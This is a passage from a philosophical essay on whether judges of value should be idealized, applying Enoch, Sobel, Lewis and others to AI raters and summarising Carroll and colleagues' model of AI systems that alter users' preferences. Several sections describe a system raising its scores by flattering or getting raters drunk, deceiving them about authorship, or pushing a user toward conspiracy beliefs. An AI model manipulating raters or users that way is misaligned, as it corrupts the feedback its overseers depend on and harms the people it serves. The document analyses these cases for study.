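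5. Without such a reason, idealization is an ad hoc repair, which theorists make only because actual reactions give bad verdicts.

Sobel describes the result as a dilemma. If a person's reasons depend on his actual wants, the man who mistakes petrol for gin has a reason to drink the petrol. If they depend on his corrected wants, the verdict is better, but the theorist can't explain why corrected wants have any special authority.

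### Four attempts at a reason

Enoch considers four reasons a theorist might give for idealizing the judge. One is the watch owner's reason, that better judges track the truth more reliably. He thinks this is the natural answer, but that anyone who accepts the second step can't give it.

Another reason to idealize is that it gives the right answers. Enoch grants this for the sake of argument, but replies that a theory needs more in its favour, since many theories could match the same verdicts, just as many curves can pass through the same ten points. Sobel doubts that theorists chose full information for this reason, since a common complaint is that nobody can work out what a fully informed person would want. Anyone rigging a theory to produce particular answers would presumably pick something easier to calculate. This is a fair point, but a theorist could have added information to deal with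 the petrol case and left the harder cases for later.

A third reason, which Lewis suggested, appeals to what people already do. Someone who wonders whether a new job would be good for her tries to imagine it in detail, then trusts her wants more. Perhaps idealization just makes this habit explicit. Enoch replies that the best explanation of the habit is a belief, perhaps an unspoken one, that imagining things well helps people discover values that don't depend on their reactions. Theorists who think reactions make things good reject that belief, so they can't use the habit to justify idealization.

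Enoch supports this reply with a parody called the Ideal Prophet Theory. Its supporters don't believe in God but claim that an act is religiously required if and only if a prophet in ideal conditions would sense that it is. Suppose these conditions include fasting, and someone asks why a fasting prophet's sense of duty should count for more. The supporters can answer that the faithful have always trusted fasting prophets. But the faithful trust them because they think fasting helps a prophet hear God. If there is no God, their practice is no reason to prefer a fasting prophet to one who has eaten.

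The last reason is revisionary. A theorist can admit that ordinary talk about value assumes independent facts, argue that there are no such facts, and propose a replacement that preserves as much of the practice as possible. People did something similar with the word "sunrise" after they learned that the Earth turns. Enoch concedes that his argument doesn't defeat this reason, though he still denies revisionary theorists the watch owner's reason. Sobel notes that Brandt, Railton, Williams and Lewis all offered their theories as revisions of roughly this kind, so the concession covers many of the theories Enoch seemed to be attacking.

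### Sobel's ice-cream test

Sobel's main reply is that Enoch overlooked the best reason to idealize the judge, which is that information and experience give a judge a more accurate idea of what an option would be like. The judge does then have an independent fact to track, but that fact is what having the option would be like, not whether the option is good.

His ice-cream test illustrates this. The testers clean the taster's palate and vary the order of the flavours so that, for example, leftover toothpaste doesn't always spoil the same one. They can choose these precautions without knowing which flavour will win, so they don't need a prior standard of which one the taster *ought* to like best, and they haven't rigged the result.

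Sobel then explains why the better-informed want deserves more authority. If a person's wants determine what is good for her, it matters whether she wants the thing itself or what she mistakenly believes it to be. The woman who wants to marry her high-school sweetheart wants the marriage as she falsely imagines it, and people commonly say in such cases that she didn't "really" want it. On this view, the requirement that she be accurately informed follows from the idea that her wants determine her good. The nineteenth-century philosopher Henry Sidgwick similarly linked a person's good to what she would desire if she could perfectly foresee what getting it would be like.

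Sobel accepts that this argument justifies an idealization only to the extent that the idealization can provide an accurate forecast. His earlier doubts about whether one person could judge several lives, or even several possible first kisses, therefore still matter.

He also attacks Enoch's assumption that actual wants are the default, which Enoch bases on the idea that a person's good shouldn't be alien to her. Visitors who ask locals which restaurants are good don't feel that the wants they form after hearing the answer belong to someone else. Meanwhile, a person can feel alienated from wants she actually has, such as a craving she wishes she could lose. If improved wants connect a person to her good at least as well as actual ones do, it's no longer clear that the theorist who idealizes has more to explain.

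Donald Hubin's view deals with the petrol case more simply, by counting only what a person now wants for its own sake. The man wants a gin and tonic, and petrol isn't one, so he has no reason to drink it. We don't need to imagine a better-informed version of him. According to Sobel, Enoch thinks this view faces the same challenge, because Hubin also has to explain why some wants count and others don't. Regan Reitsma, who defends a related view, points out that if the drinker thought carefully about dishonest waiters, he might become too frightened to want a drink in any bar, and it's hard to see why that hypothetical fear should decide what he has reason to do tonight.

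Jurjako (2026), in *Revisiting Normative Reasons from a Naturalistic Point of View*, replies that we can idealize without putting the drinker through such a process, by asking what a rational adviser who knew about the petrol would tell him as he is now. He adds that people can revise even their basic wants on reflection, and he sees no reason to give final authority to whichever wants seem basic at the moment.

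Enoch wasn't persuaded by Sobel. *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook* starts again from the observation that these theorists rarely count all actual reactions and privilege some instead. Enoch's question to Hubin also applies to Sobel. Granted that an informed want fits its object better, why should that give it more power to make the object good? The woman's want for the marriage was confused, but it was strong and it was hers. Sobel's best answer is that getting the marriage wouldn't give her what she had in mind. This is convincing for the marriage and for the petrol, but it would be less so where a reaction has nothing to do with a mistake about the object.

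### The reply from colour

Another reply turns the watch argument against itself. In *Normative reasons from a naturalistic point of view* (2024), Marko Jurjako applies the schema to colour and gives two scientific reasons for accepting that colour depends on reactions. Lights made of different wavelengths can look exactly the same, and hues form a circle, whereas wavelengths lie along a line. Some philosophers dispute this interpretation of the evidence, but Jurjako needs the view only to be respectable.

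He imagines a woman who checks an object's colour by looking at it in normal conditions. She then learns the science and concludes that being red *is* tending to look red in those conditions. This gives her no reason to change her method, and she can still explain why it's a good one. How a car looks to her tonight under an orange lamp doesn't determine how it would look at noon, so tonight's impression can be wrong, and looking at the car in daylight helps to correct it.

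Enoch claimed that we improve a procedure to track something independent of that *procedure*, and inferred that the thing must be independent of all *reactions*. The colour case shows that this doesn't follow. A tendency to produce reactions can be independent of any particular reaction, just as the time is independent of any particular watch. If a story is good when it tends to please Ann in certain conditions, her displeasure during a headache may be misleading evidence of that tendency. She then has a reason to try again tomorrow, just as someone with an unreliable watch has a reason to check a better one.

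The reply explains why a judge should get into the right conditions, but not why those conditions are the right ones. A white car also tends to look orange under an orange lamp, and the idea of a tendency doesn't explain why the car's real colour is the colour it tends to look in daylight rather than under the lamp. For colour, Jurjako can borrow the philosopher Ronald Giere's evolutionary explanation. Colour vision helps animals recognize food, mates and members of their own species, and it probably does so most reliably by day. There is no comparably good explanation of why one state of mind should be the standard for jokes.

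Tanyi (2026) raises a related objection in *Naturalism, Normativity, and Reasons*. Jurjako, who is writing about reasons for action, holds that a fact is a reason for a person X to do something if X would be disposed to act on it "in conditions where X is rational". Tanyi argues that scientists can specify the normal conditions for seeing colours fairly easily, whereas philosophers dispute what rationality is. Tanyi also thinks that people could easily revise their idea of colour because not much depended on it, but that if they gave up the idea that reasons are independent of what anyone wants, they might be abolishing reasons instead of revising them.

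Jurjako suspects that moral practice would survive the discovery that there are no mind-independent moral reasons, because rules about how to treat one another are useful to social animals. He knows of no studies that test this. The worry about abolition has little force for jokes and stories. People who call a film funny are unlikely to feel cheated if they learn that whether it is funny depends on how audiences react.

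Humour also gives Jurjako his best answer to the ideal prophet. He accepts that belief in God is essential to the religion, but thinks Enoch still has to show that belief in independent facts is equally essential to ordinary talk about reasons. People also correct their judgments of what is funny. In Crispin Wright's example, a politician's quip depends on an ambiguity in a heckler's question. Someone who misheard the question may laugh, but if the ambiguity wasn't there, the quip wasn't funny. If people corrected judgments only where they believed in independent facts, they would have to think of funniness as independent of them, like the shape of a box. Jurjako suggests that people idealize wherever they distinguish how things seem from how they are, which they can do for jokes without believing in independent comic facts.

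The evidence is less clear for reasons and morality. Jurjako cites a 2013 study by Jennifer Wright, Piper Grandjean and Cullen McWhite, in which about 51% of people classed the rightness of first-trimester abortion as a moral issue and 41% as a matter of personal choice. Most of those who considered abortion, assisted suicide and stem cell research moral issues still thought that disagreement about them was a matter of personal opinion. Enoch had anticipated such findings. He gives little weight to people's explicit opinions about the nature of value because he thinks the commitments that matter are built into the practice. Tanyi adds that believing morality to be objective falls far short of accepting Enoch's view of reasons. Jurjako answers that the studies only need to be neutral for his purposes, because Enoch's argument works only if ordinary practice assumes independent facts.

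### Deceived, drunk and flattered readers

Sobel's reason for idealizing the judge works well when the judge has been lied to. If Ann approves of the system's story because she thinks a famous novelist wrote it, she approves of a story that doesn't exist, namely this text written by that novelist.

Drunkenness is a less clear case. A drunk person who decides to get a tattoo may be badly wrong about what it will be like to have one, so Sobel can discount that decision. But a drunk reader laughing at a story isn't predicting anything, and she knows exactly what it is like to read it drunk. Sobel uses his account for choices between options, and applying it to her enjoyment requires treating that enjoyment as a prediction about some other reading.

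Ice cream eaten just after brushing one's teeth has a real taste, but the testers avoid it because people don't usually eat ice cream then, so it would be a poor guide to later occasions. If someone always brushed his teeth before dessert, a test with a clean palate would wrongly predict how ice cream will taste to him. Sobel's reason therefore favours judges in the conditions in which people will actually have the thing, which need not be good conditions.

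Suppose readers give the system's story a 6 when sober and an 8 after drinks, and give a rival story a 7 either way. If a share *p* of all readings take place after drinks, the system's story will average 6 + 2*p*, which is more than 7 once *p* passes one half. Sober readers would give the best forecast for a story that people read on the morning train, but drunk readers might give the best one for a story performed in a bar. If the system's host starts serving drinks before every reading, the accurate forecast becomes the drunk readers' 8 rather than the sober readers' 6.

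Flattery is harder still to discount on Sobel's grounds. A flattered reader can follow every sentence and know who wrote it, and the compliment might even be true. One could say that the option is the story without the compliment, and that flattery distorts the reading as toothpaste distorts the taste of ice cream. That works as long as other readers will get the story alone. If the system compliments everybody, a forecast without compliments would be wrong about what readers will experience. Discounting the flattered score therefore requires the further claim that a score should be about the story and not the reader, a premise Pettit's account also needed.

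Sobel mentions but sets aside a different justification, that wants formed with accurate information are as much under the influence of reason as wants can be, and so belong to a more rational person. This might help exclude a drunk judge, as might Jurjako's conditions of rationality. His rational person reliably takes in information, reflects properly and avoids acts and thoughts that would defeat her own concerns. Several glasses of wine would probably disqualify her. But enjoying a pun while drunk isn't a mistake in reasoning, and a flattered reader can meet all these conditions. Tanyi also warns that a theorist who uses "rational" to justify idealizing the judge must not build a view about which reactions are valuable into the word.

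The appeal to error has a similar limit. People say the morning after a party that a joke they laughed at while drunk wasn't really funny, which suggests that they treat drunk amusement as fallible. They also say "you had to be there", which suggests that the sober listener is missing something. If people can be wrong about what is funny, some conditions must be bad for judging it, but this doesn't settle whether the bad conditions are those at the party or those the next morning.

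The philosopher Dale Dorsey argues that critics and defenders of idealization have both overlooked that it can play very different roles in a theory of a person's good. The three readers show how much the corrections can differ. Telling Ann the truth about the author changes what she thinks she is reading, while sobering her up changes her condition but leaves her beliefs about the story much as they were. A good reason for the first correction needn't be a reason for the second.

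### Sober and informed raters

A developer's instruction that "raters should be sober and informed" needs no special defence for factual questions. Who is president of South Africa doesn't depend on the raters, so the watch owner's reason applies, and sober, informed raters will be right more often.

It also applies, though less directly, when hired raters judge stories that other people will read. If a story's quality consists in its readers' enjoyment, the raters' approval is only a forecast of that enjoyment, and a developer can check how accurate it is. The best forecasters are the raters whose reactions match the readers', and they may not be the sober and informed ones. If readers will be tired, tired raters may predict their enjoyment better. If readers will believe that a famous novelist wrote the story, raters who believe it too may give more accurate scores. A developer who still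 wants to exclude misled raters must think that misled readers' enjoyment counts for less. Sobel's argument supports that view when the readers have been lied to, but it doesn't support excluding raters who drink if the readers will be drinking too.

Finally, a developer could have a reason to idealize the judge even if they hold that the raters' own approval is what makes an answer good. On that view, excluding a drunk rater changes the standard without making the measurement more accurate. But developers use ratings to choose between systems and to train them, so they could reasonably prefer a standard that is harder to manipulate. If a system can raise its scores by getting raters drunk or flattering them, the scores are a poor way to find out which system writes better stories, assuming "better" describes the text.

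That reason for idealizing doesn't require independent facts about quality, so it suits the revisionary kind of theory that Enoch doesn't rule out. But the developer has to admit that people adopt sober, unflattered approval as a standard because of what they want ratings for. Someone who wanted ratings for another purpose, such as filling a bar on a Friday night, could sensibly adopt a different standard.

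## Judges who are changed by what they judge

Drunkenness wears off, so sobriety can be one of the conditions under which a reader's reaction counts. Other influences are permanent. Suppose a company sells a pill that permanently makes dull stories enjoyable, and everybody takes it. The readers aren't drunk, misinformed or partial, and they will react the same way tomorrow. Before the pill, they gave one dull story a 3 and a thriller an 8. Afterwards they give the dull story a 9 and the thriller still an 8, though neither story has changed.

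According to the schema, a story is good if and only if it would please readers in normal conditions. That doesn't settle whether the dull story has become good, because "readers" could mean readers as they are at the time in question or as they were before the pill.

### Fixing the judges in place

If "readers" means readers as they are at the time, the dull story becomes good when people take the pill. If it means readers as they actually are now, without the pill, the story stays bad and the pill only makes people enjoy it. Choosing the second reading is called rigidification. It ties a quality to the reactions judges are disposed to have as things actually are, so changing the judges doesn't change the quality.

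*How to Speak of the Colors* (Johnston 1992) sets out both readings for red. Red could be the disposition to look red to standard perceivers, or to standard perceivers "as they actually are". On the second, rigid reading, tomatoes would still be red in a world where ordinary people saw them as green.

The rigid reading seems right for colours but wrong for "nauseating". If a pill stopped everyone from feeling sick at the smell of rotten fish, the smell would no longer be nauseating. For "good story", people could reasonably choose either reading.

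In ethics, the main argument for rigidifying is what Vallentyne calls the problem of depraved reactions. If a change in the atmosphere made everyone approve of torture for fun, a non-rigid account would imply that such torture was permissible in that world. A rigid account avoids this because it defines permissibility only by dispositions fixed in advance.

Vallentyne then argues that rigidifying changes a theory more than its defenders tend to notice. He compares it with the word "water". People may identify water as the clear stuff that they drink and that flows in rivers, but the word refers to H2O, so a different clear liquid in the rivers of a distant planet wouldn't be water. Similarly, if "good" refers to whatever features of stories please actual readers now, then being good is just having those features, and a story that had them would be good even if nobody enjoyed it any more.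 He concludes that rigid accounts are a form of objectivism, in which people's reactions explain how the word got its meaning but play no part in the quality itself.

In this argument, a long list of alternatives ("has this feature, or that one, or that one") counts as a single feature. Vallentyne admits that this is a generous use of "feature". The features that make things funny may have little in common except that they amuse people. If so, it would be odd to care about the objective quality apart from the amusement.

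Lewis, whom Vallentyne lists among the defenders of rigid accounts, called his own theory subjectivist. Rigidifying seems to answer his worry about seasickness and petty sleaze, since they wouldn't have been values even if people had been disposed to value them. Lewis thought this only made the worry harder to express. People with those dispositions would have tied the word "value" to them, just as we tie it to ours, so "seasickness is a value" would have been true when they said it.

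People who have taken the pill can do the same. When they call the dull story good, they mean that it has the features that please readers as *they* actually are, and they are right. Ann's claims about the story before and after the pill could both be true and not contradict each other. Relativism likewise implied that Ann and Ben did not really disagree about Vegemite, but here both parties are Ann.

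Vallentyne recognizes that a word tied to its speaker's present dispositions behaves like "now", whose reference changes with the time of speaking. One possible remedy he mentions is to tie the word to the reactions of the people who first used it. Readers who have taken the pill would then be wrong about the dull story. But present readers might be wrong too, because the first people to call things funny presumably laughed at many things that modern audiences don't find funny. It would be strange if their laughter determined whether a comedian is funny tonight.

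So rigidifying stops a quality from varying with its judges, as Vallentyne argues, but it gives present judges no better claim than later ones. Anyone who sides with the readers before the pill needs another reason. Readers who take the pill can still tell stories apart, since they rank the thriller and the dull story in the opposite order, so the reason can't be that they have lost this ability. Objecting to every lasting change would also rule out learning enough politics to follow satire, which changes what a reader is disposed to enjoy. Someone who tied "good" strictly to her reactions at twenty could never discover that she had been missing something.

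### When the test changes the result

The pill would change the judges whether or not anyone wanted their verdict. A second problem arises when putting the judge or the thing into the right conditions changes it. Johnston's example is a shy but intuitive chameleon. It is green in the dark, but it senses when somebody is about to look at it and blushes bright red, so it wouldn't look green if anyone viewed it in good light.

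Rhodopsin, the light-sensitive chemical in the rods of the human retina, behaves similarly. It is crimson until light bleaches it, first to yellow and then to transparent. Johnston adds that people can still see the crimson in light too dim to cause the change, so rhodopsin, unlike the chameleon, can be seen in its original color.

Philosophers call the underlying mistake the conditional fallacy, a name from a 1978 paper by Robert Shope. The mistake is to define what a thing is like by what would happen under some condition, when that condition might change the thing.

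*Finkish Dispositions* (Lewis 1997) discusses the same mistake in the analysis of dispositions such as fragility. On the simple analysis, a glass is fragile if and only if it would break if struck. But suppose a sorcerer resolves to cast a spell that toughens a fragile glass the instant anything hits it. The glass wouldn't break if struck, but it is still fragile, because the sorcerer hasn't touched it yet and it is exactly like the other fragile glasses from the same production line. A disposition that would vanish when put to the test is called finkish, after C. B. Martin's "electro-fink", a machine that makes a wire live, or stops it being live, whenever a conductor touches it.

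On Lewis's repair, somewhat simplified, a thing has a disposition if it has some intrinsic property that would combine with the test to cause the response, provided the thing kept the property for long enough. The sorcerer's glass has such a property, namely whatever structure makes its neighbours break, and so does the chameleon's skin in the dark.

Holding everything about the glass fixed would be a mistake, because a glass that couldn't bend or vibrate wouldn't break. Holding everything about a reader fixed would be a mistake too, because a story pleases her through some of the changes it makes in her. Readers of Anthony Burgess's *A Clockwork Orange*, for example, pick up its invented slang as they go, and a reader whose mind stayed exactly as it was on page one would never enjoy the book.

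Lewis points out that the judge may change rather than the thing being judged. A disc might be disposed to look yellow to someone who would lose the ability to see yellow when she encountered it. He says the disc is disposed to affect the person she would be if she kept that ability. The same answer covers Saul Kripke's "killer yellow", an imaginary shade that instantly kills anyone who sees it.

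For example, a good judge of a joke that depends on a Latin pun must understand the pun. If somebody explains it, the audience meets this condition but doesn't laugh. The joke may still be very funny to people who already know Latin, so the right test is to find such people, or perhaps to teach the audience the vocabulary a week earlier. Explaining a satire's references before each rereading could distort its scores in the same way.

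Lewis also argues that some concepts require the response to come about in the standard way, while others don't. He imagines a man who hates styrofoam and tears up any styrofoam dish that he hears being struck. Striking the dish reliably leads to its breaking, but it would be misleading at best to call it fragile. By contrast, HIV counts as lethal even though it kills indirectly, by leaving the body open to other infections. Suppose a publisher slips the pill to anyone who opens a certain dull book, so that readers reliably enjoy it. Whether that makes it a good book depends on whether "good" works like "fragile" or like "lethal".

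### Wright's proviso

Crispin Wright proposed a different repair, which moves the conditions to the front of the definition:

- Original: a thing is green if and only if, were conditions good, it would look green.
- With the proviso: were conditions good, then the thing would be green if and only if it looked green.

The shy chameleon is no longer a counterexample to the second version, because in good light it is red and looks red. But this version doesn't say what makes the chameleon green in the dark. The "if" also has to be about what would happen. In elementary logic, an "if" statement counts as true whenever its condition is not met, and nobody has ever met the conditions for being an ideal observer. On that reading, any subject would pass the test as long as its ideal conditions could not be met.

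The proviso helps less with the joke. It handles the chameleon because the animal really does change colour in good light, so the definition still gets its colour right. But explaining a joke doesn't change it. The informed audience doesn't laugh, so the definition implies that the joke isn't funny. Wright would have to add that the audience mustn't have *become* informed in a way that spoils the joke, and that is hard to spell out without saying what a proper reaction to the joke would be.

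Another kind of counterexample affects even qualities like colour, because reacting to a thing can change it. Imagine a chameleon that stays green in good light until somebody judges it to be green, and then turns red at once. Conditions are good throughout, but the animal is red whenever anyone's verdict is "green". In a similar way, a child's singing can be charming until the child notices a listener smiling and starts to perform.

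Judging can also change the judge's preferences. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews research in which people who had chosen between two options often came to value the chosen one more and the rejected one less. The effect was most common when their initial preferences were weak or uncertain. A rater who picks one of two nearly equal stories may therefore prefer it afterwards partly because she picked it. Her second rating would agree with her first, but the agreement wouldn't show that she had a preference before anyone asked.

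### Systems that change what their users want

Computer scientists face the same choice between earlier and later judges when they design a system that interacts with one person for a long time. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) extends the standard mathematical model of such a system. In the standard model, the system acts, the situation changes, and a fixed reward function scores each step. The paper adds the person's cognitive state, which covers preferences, beliefs and emotions, and gives each cognitive state its own reward function. The system's actions can change the person's cognitive state, so the same action may get a different score depending on which version of the person scores it.

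In Carroll and colleagues' main example, a system can either expose Bob to conspiracy theories or do nothing. In his natural state, Bob scores exposure at −100, but if the system exposes him, he becomes a conspiracy theorist who scores further exposure at +100. Natural Bob would want the system never to show him this material, even if he became a believer, while the believer would want it always to do so, even if he stopped believing. They call this normative ambiguity, because no policy is best by both standards.

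They compare eight objectives that a designer might choose.

| Objective | Whose evaluation counts | Main failure |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's at each moment | Rewards turning the person into someone easier to please |
| Final reward | The person's at the end, applied to everything before | Ignores all earlier objections |
| Initial reward | The person's at the start | Locks in the starting preferences, or pushes the person away from them |
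| Natural shifts reward | Those the person would have developed without the system | Gives up on improving the person's preferences, and can still reward bad influence |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person's at each moment, provided the system doesn't alter how they develop | May leave the system with almost nothing to do |
| Myopic reward | The person's now, ignoring the future | Still allows quick influence such as clickbait, and makes the system less capable |
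| Privileged reward | One set of preferences that the designer considers correct | The designer must justify the choice, and the system may still push the person away from it |
| ParetoUD | Every state the person could reach; none may rate the result worse than having no system | Often permits only inaction |

Real-time reward corresponds to the non-rigid reading of the schema. If doing nothing scores zero, exposing Bob for *n* steps gives a total reward of 100(*n* − 2), which is positive from the third step on. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for simple cases with two cognitive states, where the person cannot return to the first state after leaving it. A system that plans far enough ahead will always influence the person if the long-run average score after doing so is higher than the best average without it.

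The pill fits this pattern. Suppose a reader's enjoyment of each day's reading is 8. If she takes the pill, it is 0 for one day and 9 every day after that. Over nine days the total is 72 either way. Over ten days it is 81 with the pill and 80 without, so a system that plans ten days ahead would give her the pill.

Final reward is worse, because Bob scores everything after the system has changed him, and a single step is enough to make exposure worthwhile. Carroll and colleagues think standard RLHF resembles this objective, because raters compare answers after reading them, when an answer may already have flattered or misled them. They acknowledge that such analogies depend on simplifying assumptions.

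Initial reward applies rigidification to one person. It protects natural Bob, because a system that uses his original scores will leave him alone. But it protects a conspiracy theorist equally well. If Bob starts out believing a conspiracy theory and later happens to lose that belief, the system will work to restore it. Updating the system's record of his preferences may not help, because at each update the believer will ask to stay as he is.

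Using a person's original preferences also doesn't guarantee that the system will leave the person alone. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would dislike being one. A system that serves his original ambition will encourage him to write, and will keep doing so even while he rates every day of it −10. Privileged reward can fail in the same way. Carroll and colleagues classify Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition as a form of privileged reward.

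ParetoUD, one of Carroll and colleagues' proposals, allows influence only if every version of the person that the system could produce would find the result at least as good as having no system. Among the policies that pass, it picks one that can't be improved for one version without making it worse for another. ParetoUD can't harm any version of Bob by that version's own standards. But natural Bob objects to any exposure, so the only policy that passes is to do nothing. When this happens, they suggest that designers consider whether to build the system at all.

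They also observe that the same numbers can describe influence that seems desirable. Bob could instead be someone who hates exercise until a coach talks him into a few weeks of it, and then loves it. Most people would side with the later Bob in that story and the earlier Bob in the conspiracy one. If so, no rule that looks only at the scores and their order can give the right answer in both.

The model's reward functions can't directly score a change from one set of preferences to another, which Carroll and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation. Bob therefore can't say that he is willing to change his mind in response to evidence but not to pressure, a distinction that might separate the two stories. Carroll and colleagues also assume that the system knows how the person's preferences will develop, and their examples are very small. These examples can show that each objective can fail, but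 not how often it would fail with real users.

Later work has mostly restated the problem. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) points out that developers can assume fixed preferences either by training a system towards one unchanging set of values or by personalizing it to whatever a user seems to want now. Holding on to old preferences has drawbacks even when the system hasn't influenced anybody. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) cites simulations in which people's preferences shifted while the reward model stayed the same, a mismatch that could lead a system to exploit flaws in its reward or drift from its goals.

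Kanwal and Tran propose that designers should govern how preferences develop over time, instead of satisfying the preferences of one moment. They want those changes to be, among other things, coherent, reflectively endorsed and protected against manipulation. These aims are sensible, but whether people endorse a change on reflection may depend on when they reflect. Readers who have taken the pill could calmly reflect and be glad they took it, though Ann might have refused it the day before. Kanwal and Tran also defend some deliberate shaping of preferences, for example by schools and public health campaigns, in response to preferences distorted by addiction or misinformation. To apply that to stories, a designer would have to decide whether the taste for thrillers or the taste for dull stories is the distorted one.

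## Approval won by deception

A lie gives a reader a false belief but leaves her taste alone, whereas a pill that makes dull stories enjoyable changes her taste permanently. Somebody can correct the false belief, so if Ann praises a story because the system told her that a famous novelist wrote it, a researcher can tell her the truth and see whether she still praises it.

### What a lie can be about

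A lie can win approval by misleading the judge about any of these:

- The thing itself. An answer cites invented statistics, and the reader accepts it as correct.
- Its origin. A forger sells his own painting as a Vermeer, or a system credits its story to a novelist.
- Its standing, meaning how other people value it. A shop makes up a high price or a page of glowing reviews.

When a quality consists in people's reactions, lying about those reactions misreports the quality itself. On some accounts, for example, people's enjoyment is what makes a story good, so invented reviews that misreport this enjoyment also misreport how good the story is. These reviews can even come true if readers who expect a wonderful story enjoy it more, whereas invented reviews of a kettle don't make it boil water any better.

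Readers of novels and spectators at magic shows also enjoy things that aren't real, but nobody has deceived them. The spectators know that the magician hasn't sawn anyone in half, and they bought tickets to see the illusion. Their consent covers only that illusion. A stage mentalist and a fraudulent medium may use the same technique to guess a dead relative's name, but only the mentalist's audience has agreed to it. In 2006 readers learned that James Frey had made up parts of his memoir *A Million Little Pieces*, and his publisher offered refunds. Readers would have had no grounds for complaint if he had sold the same text as a novel.

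### The disclosure test

A reaction passes the disclosure test if the judge would still have it after learning how it came about. The test requires much less than theories that give the judge full information. Ann only has to learn what caused her reaction, and a researcher can run the test on real people.

The test gives sensible results in plain cases. Someone who accepted an answer because of its statistics will stop accepting it when she learns they were invented. A novel passes because its readers already know the characters don't exist. The result is less clear when the deception is a false price. A drinker who learns that her $90 wine really costs $10 will probably refuse to pay $90 for the next bottle, but she may truthfully say she enjoyed the glass. Her valuation fails the test but her enjoyment may pass, so anyone using the test has to specify which reaction it applies to.

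The test can also reject a fair reaction. Once a magician explains how he made a coin vanish, the spectators are no longer astonished, though he never cheated them. Their astonishment depended on not knowing the method, so applying the test destroys the reaction it was supposed to examine. This is the conditional fallacy again. Prejudice can have a similar effect. Suppose a juror at an orchestra audition admires a cellist playing behind a screen, but loses his admiration when he learns that the cellist is a woman. The test rejects his admiration, yet his first verdict was the better one. A defender of the test can reply that her sex played no part in producing his admiration, so the test doesn't require anyone to tell him.

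The test can also fail in the opposite way, when a reaction survives for a bad reason. Suppose a company falsely claims that monks roast its coffee, and Ben drinks it every morning for ten years, at first mainly because he likes the idea of monks roasting it. When he learns that it comes from an ordinary factory, he doesn't mind and keeps buying it, because by then he likes what he is used to. His liking passes the test even though a lie produced it.

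Early disclosure helps with one failure, because telling Ben the truth before his first cup would remove the effect of habit. But it makes the other worse, because explaining a magic trick before the show would spoil it even more than explaining it afterwards.

The timing of disclosure also matters in practice. In *Try It, You'll Like It* (2006), Leonard Lee, Shane Frederick and Dan Ariely asked pub customers to compare ordinary beer with the same beer plus a few drops of balsamic vinegar. Some customers never learned about the vinegar, some learned before tasting, and some learned after tasting but before giving their preference. Nearly 400 people took part in three experiments, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Strange Brew*. In two of them, both the uninformed and the late-informed customers preferred the vinegar beer, and in the third, which used a different beer,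 they split about evenly. Only learning beforehand significantly reduced the preference for the vinegar beer.

The liking for vinegar beer therefore passes the disclosure test if drinkers learn about the vinegar after tasting, but fails if they learn before. If the word "vinegar" made the beer taste worse, early disclosure distorted the drinkers' judgment, which is roughly how the Association for Psychological Science interprets the result. But customers told after tasting may also have stuck with an opinion they had already formed, as Ben did with his coffee.

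### False prices and invented reviews

*Marketing actions can modulate neural representations of experienced pleasantness* (Plassmann, O'Doherty and colleagues, 2008) reports the best-known experiment on false standing. Twenty volunteers sipped Cabernet Sauvignon in a brain scanner after being told that they would taste five wines, priced at $5, $10, $35, $45 and $90 a bottle. There were only three wines, one presented as both the $5 and the $45 wine and another as both the $10 and the $90 wine. The volunteers liked the same wine more at the higher price, and activity rose in the medial orbitofrontal cortex, a brain area that many neuroscientists think encodes how pleasant an experience is. When the volunteers later tasted the samples without prices, they liked the cheapest wine best.

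Two of the researchers interpreted this differently. Baba Shiv told Stanford (2008) that price was essentially changing people's experience of the product. Antonio Rangel, more cautiously, told Caltech that the brain activity was, strictly speaking, the only firm finding, though he found it hard to believe that the experience hadn't changed. He suggested that because a single sip gives the brain a noisy signal, and price and quality usually go together, it makes sense for the brain to use price as further evidence. On this explanation, the drinker is reasonably combining two sources of information, one of which someone has falsified.

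The 2008 comparison doesn't show whether the high price added pleasure or the low price took it away. Schmidt, Skvortsova and colleagues (2017), in *How context alters value*, repeated the experiment with 30 people and added a blind tasting a week later. The wines averaged 5.03 blind, 5.21 with an €18 label and 4.19 with a €3 label, so most of the gap between the labels came from the cheap one lowering ratings. Goldstein (2020), in *Half-Blind Tasting*, found the same imbalance in a pilot without deception, where a $5 tag had a stronger effect than a $50 tag.

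Outside the laboratory, the pattern was the reverse. Werner, Birkhaeuer and colleagues (2021), in *Price information influences the subjective experience of wine*, ran a tasting for 140 visitors at a public university event in Basel. Quadrupling the stated price of a 10-franc wine raised its pleasantness ratings, but marking a 65-franc wine down to 16 francs didn't lower its ratings. Almenberg and Dreber revealed high or low prices before or after tasting and also found that a low price didn't lower ratings. A high price revealed before tasting raised ratings, but only among women.

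The disagreement matters for deciding what the lie does. In Schmidt and colleagues' data, people who believed the high price rated the wine much as they did with no price, so it's hard to say that the label distorted anything. In Werner and colleagues' data, the false price created enjoyment that the wine alone didn't. Werner and colleagues told all the tasters the truth only after collecting the last ratings, so they didn't test whether disclosure would change those ratings.

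When a product's quality is separate from its reputation, lies about its reputation simply cost buyers money. Akesson, Hahn and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of Fake Reviews on Demand and Welfare*, ran an online shopping experiment with 10,000 people in the United Kingdom. Fake reviews made participants more likely to choose worse products, which cost them an estimated 12 cents per dollar spent. Some participants first received a lesson about fake reviews, which cut the harm by an estimated 44%. A general warning like this is a weak form of disclosure because it doesn't identify which reviews are false. *Misinformation and Mistrust*, which models shoppers on Amazon, attributes most of buyers' losses to the bad purchases that fake reviews cause, and less to shoppers' general distrust of ratings.

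### Who made it

Lies about origin also raise the disputed question of whether origin should count at all. In 1937 the art historian Abraham Bredius hailed a newly found picture of the supper at Emmaus as perhaps Vermeer's masterpiece. In 1945 the Dutch painter Han van Meegeren confessed that he had painted it himself. The canvas had not changed, but its admirers had lost their reason to call it a masterpiece. Perhaps they had liked Vermeer's name more than the picture, or perhaps they had admired the picture as something Vermeer achieved in the seventeenth century, which it was not.

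Machine-written text makes the question easier to study because researchers can change the label without changing the words. In *The human-authorship halo* (Haverals, 2025), 556 people and 13 AI models judged passages by the French writer Raymond Queneau and GPT-4's versions of them. Some judges saw no labels, some saw true labels and some saw swapped labels. Both people and models favoured passages labelled as human, and the same feature could count for or against a passage depending on its supposed author. In a second study, the human label gave passages an advantage of 25.8 percentage points among AI judges. Replacing human raters with models therefore doesn't remove this bias.

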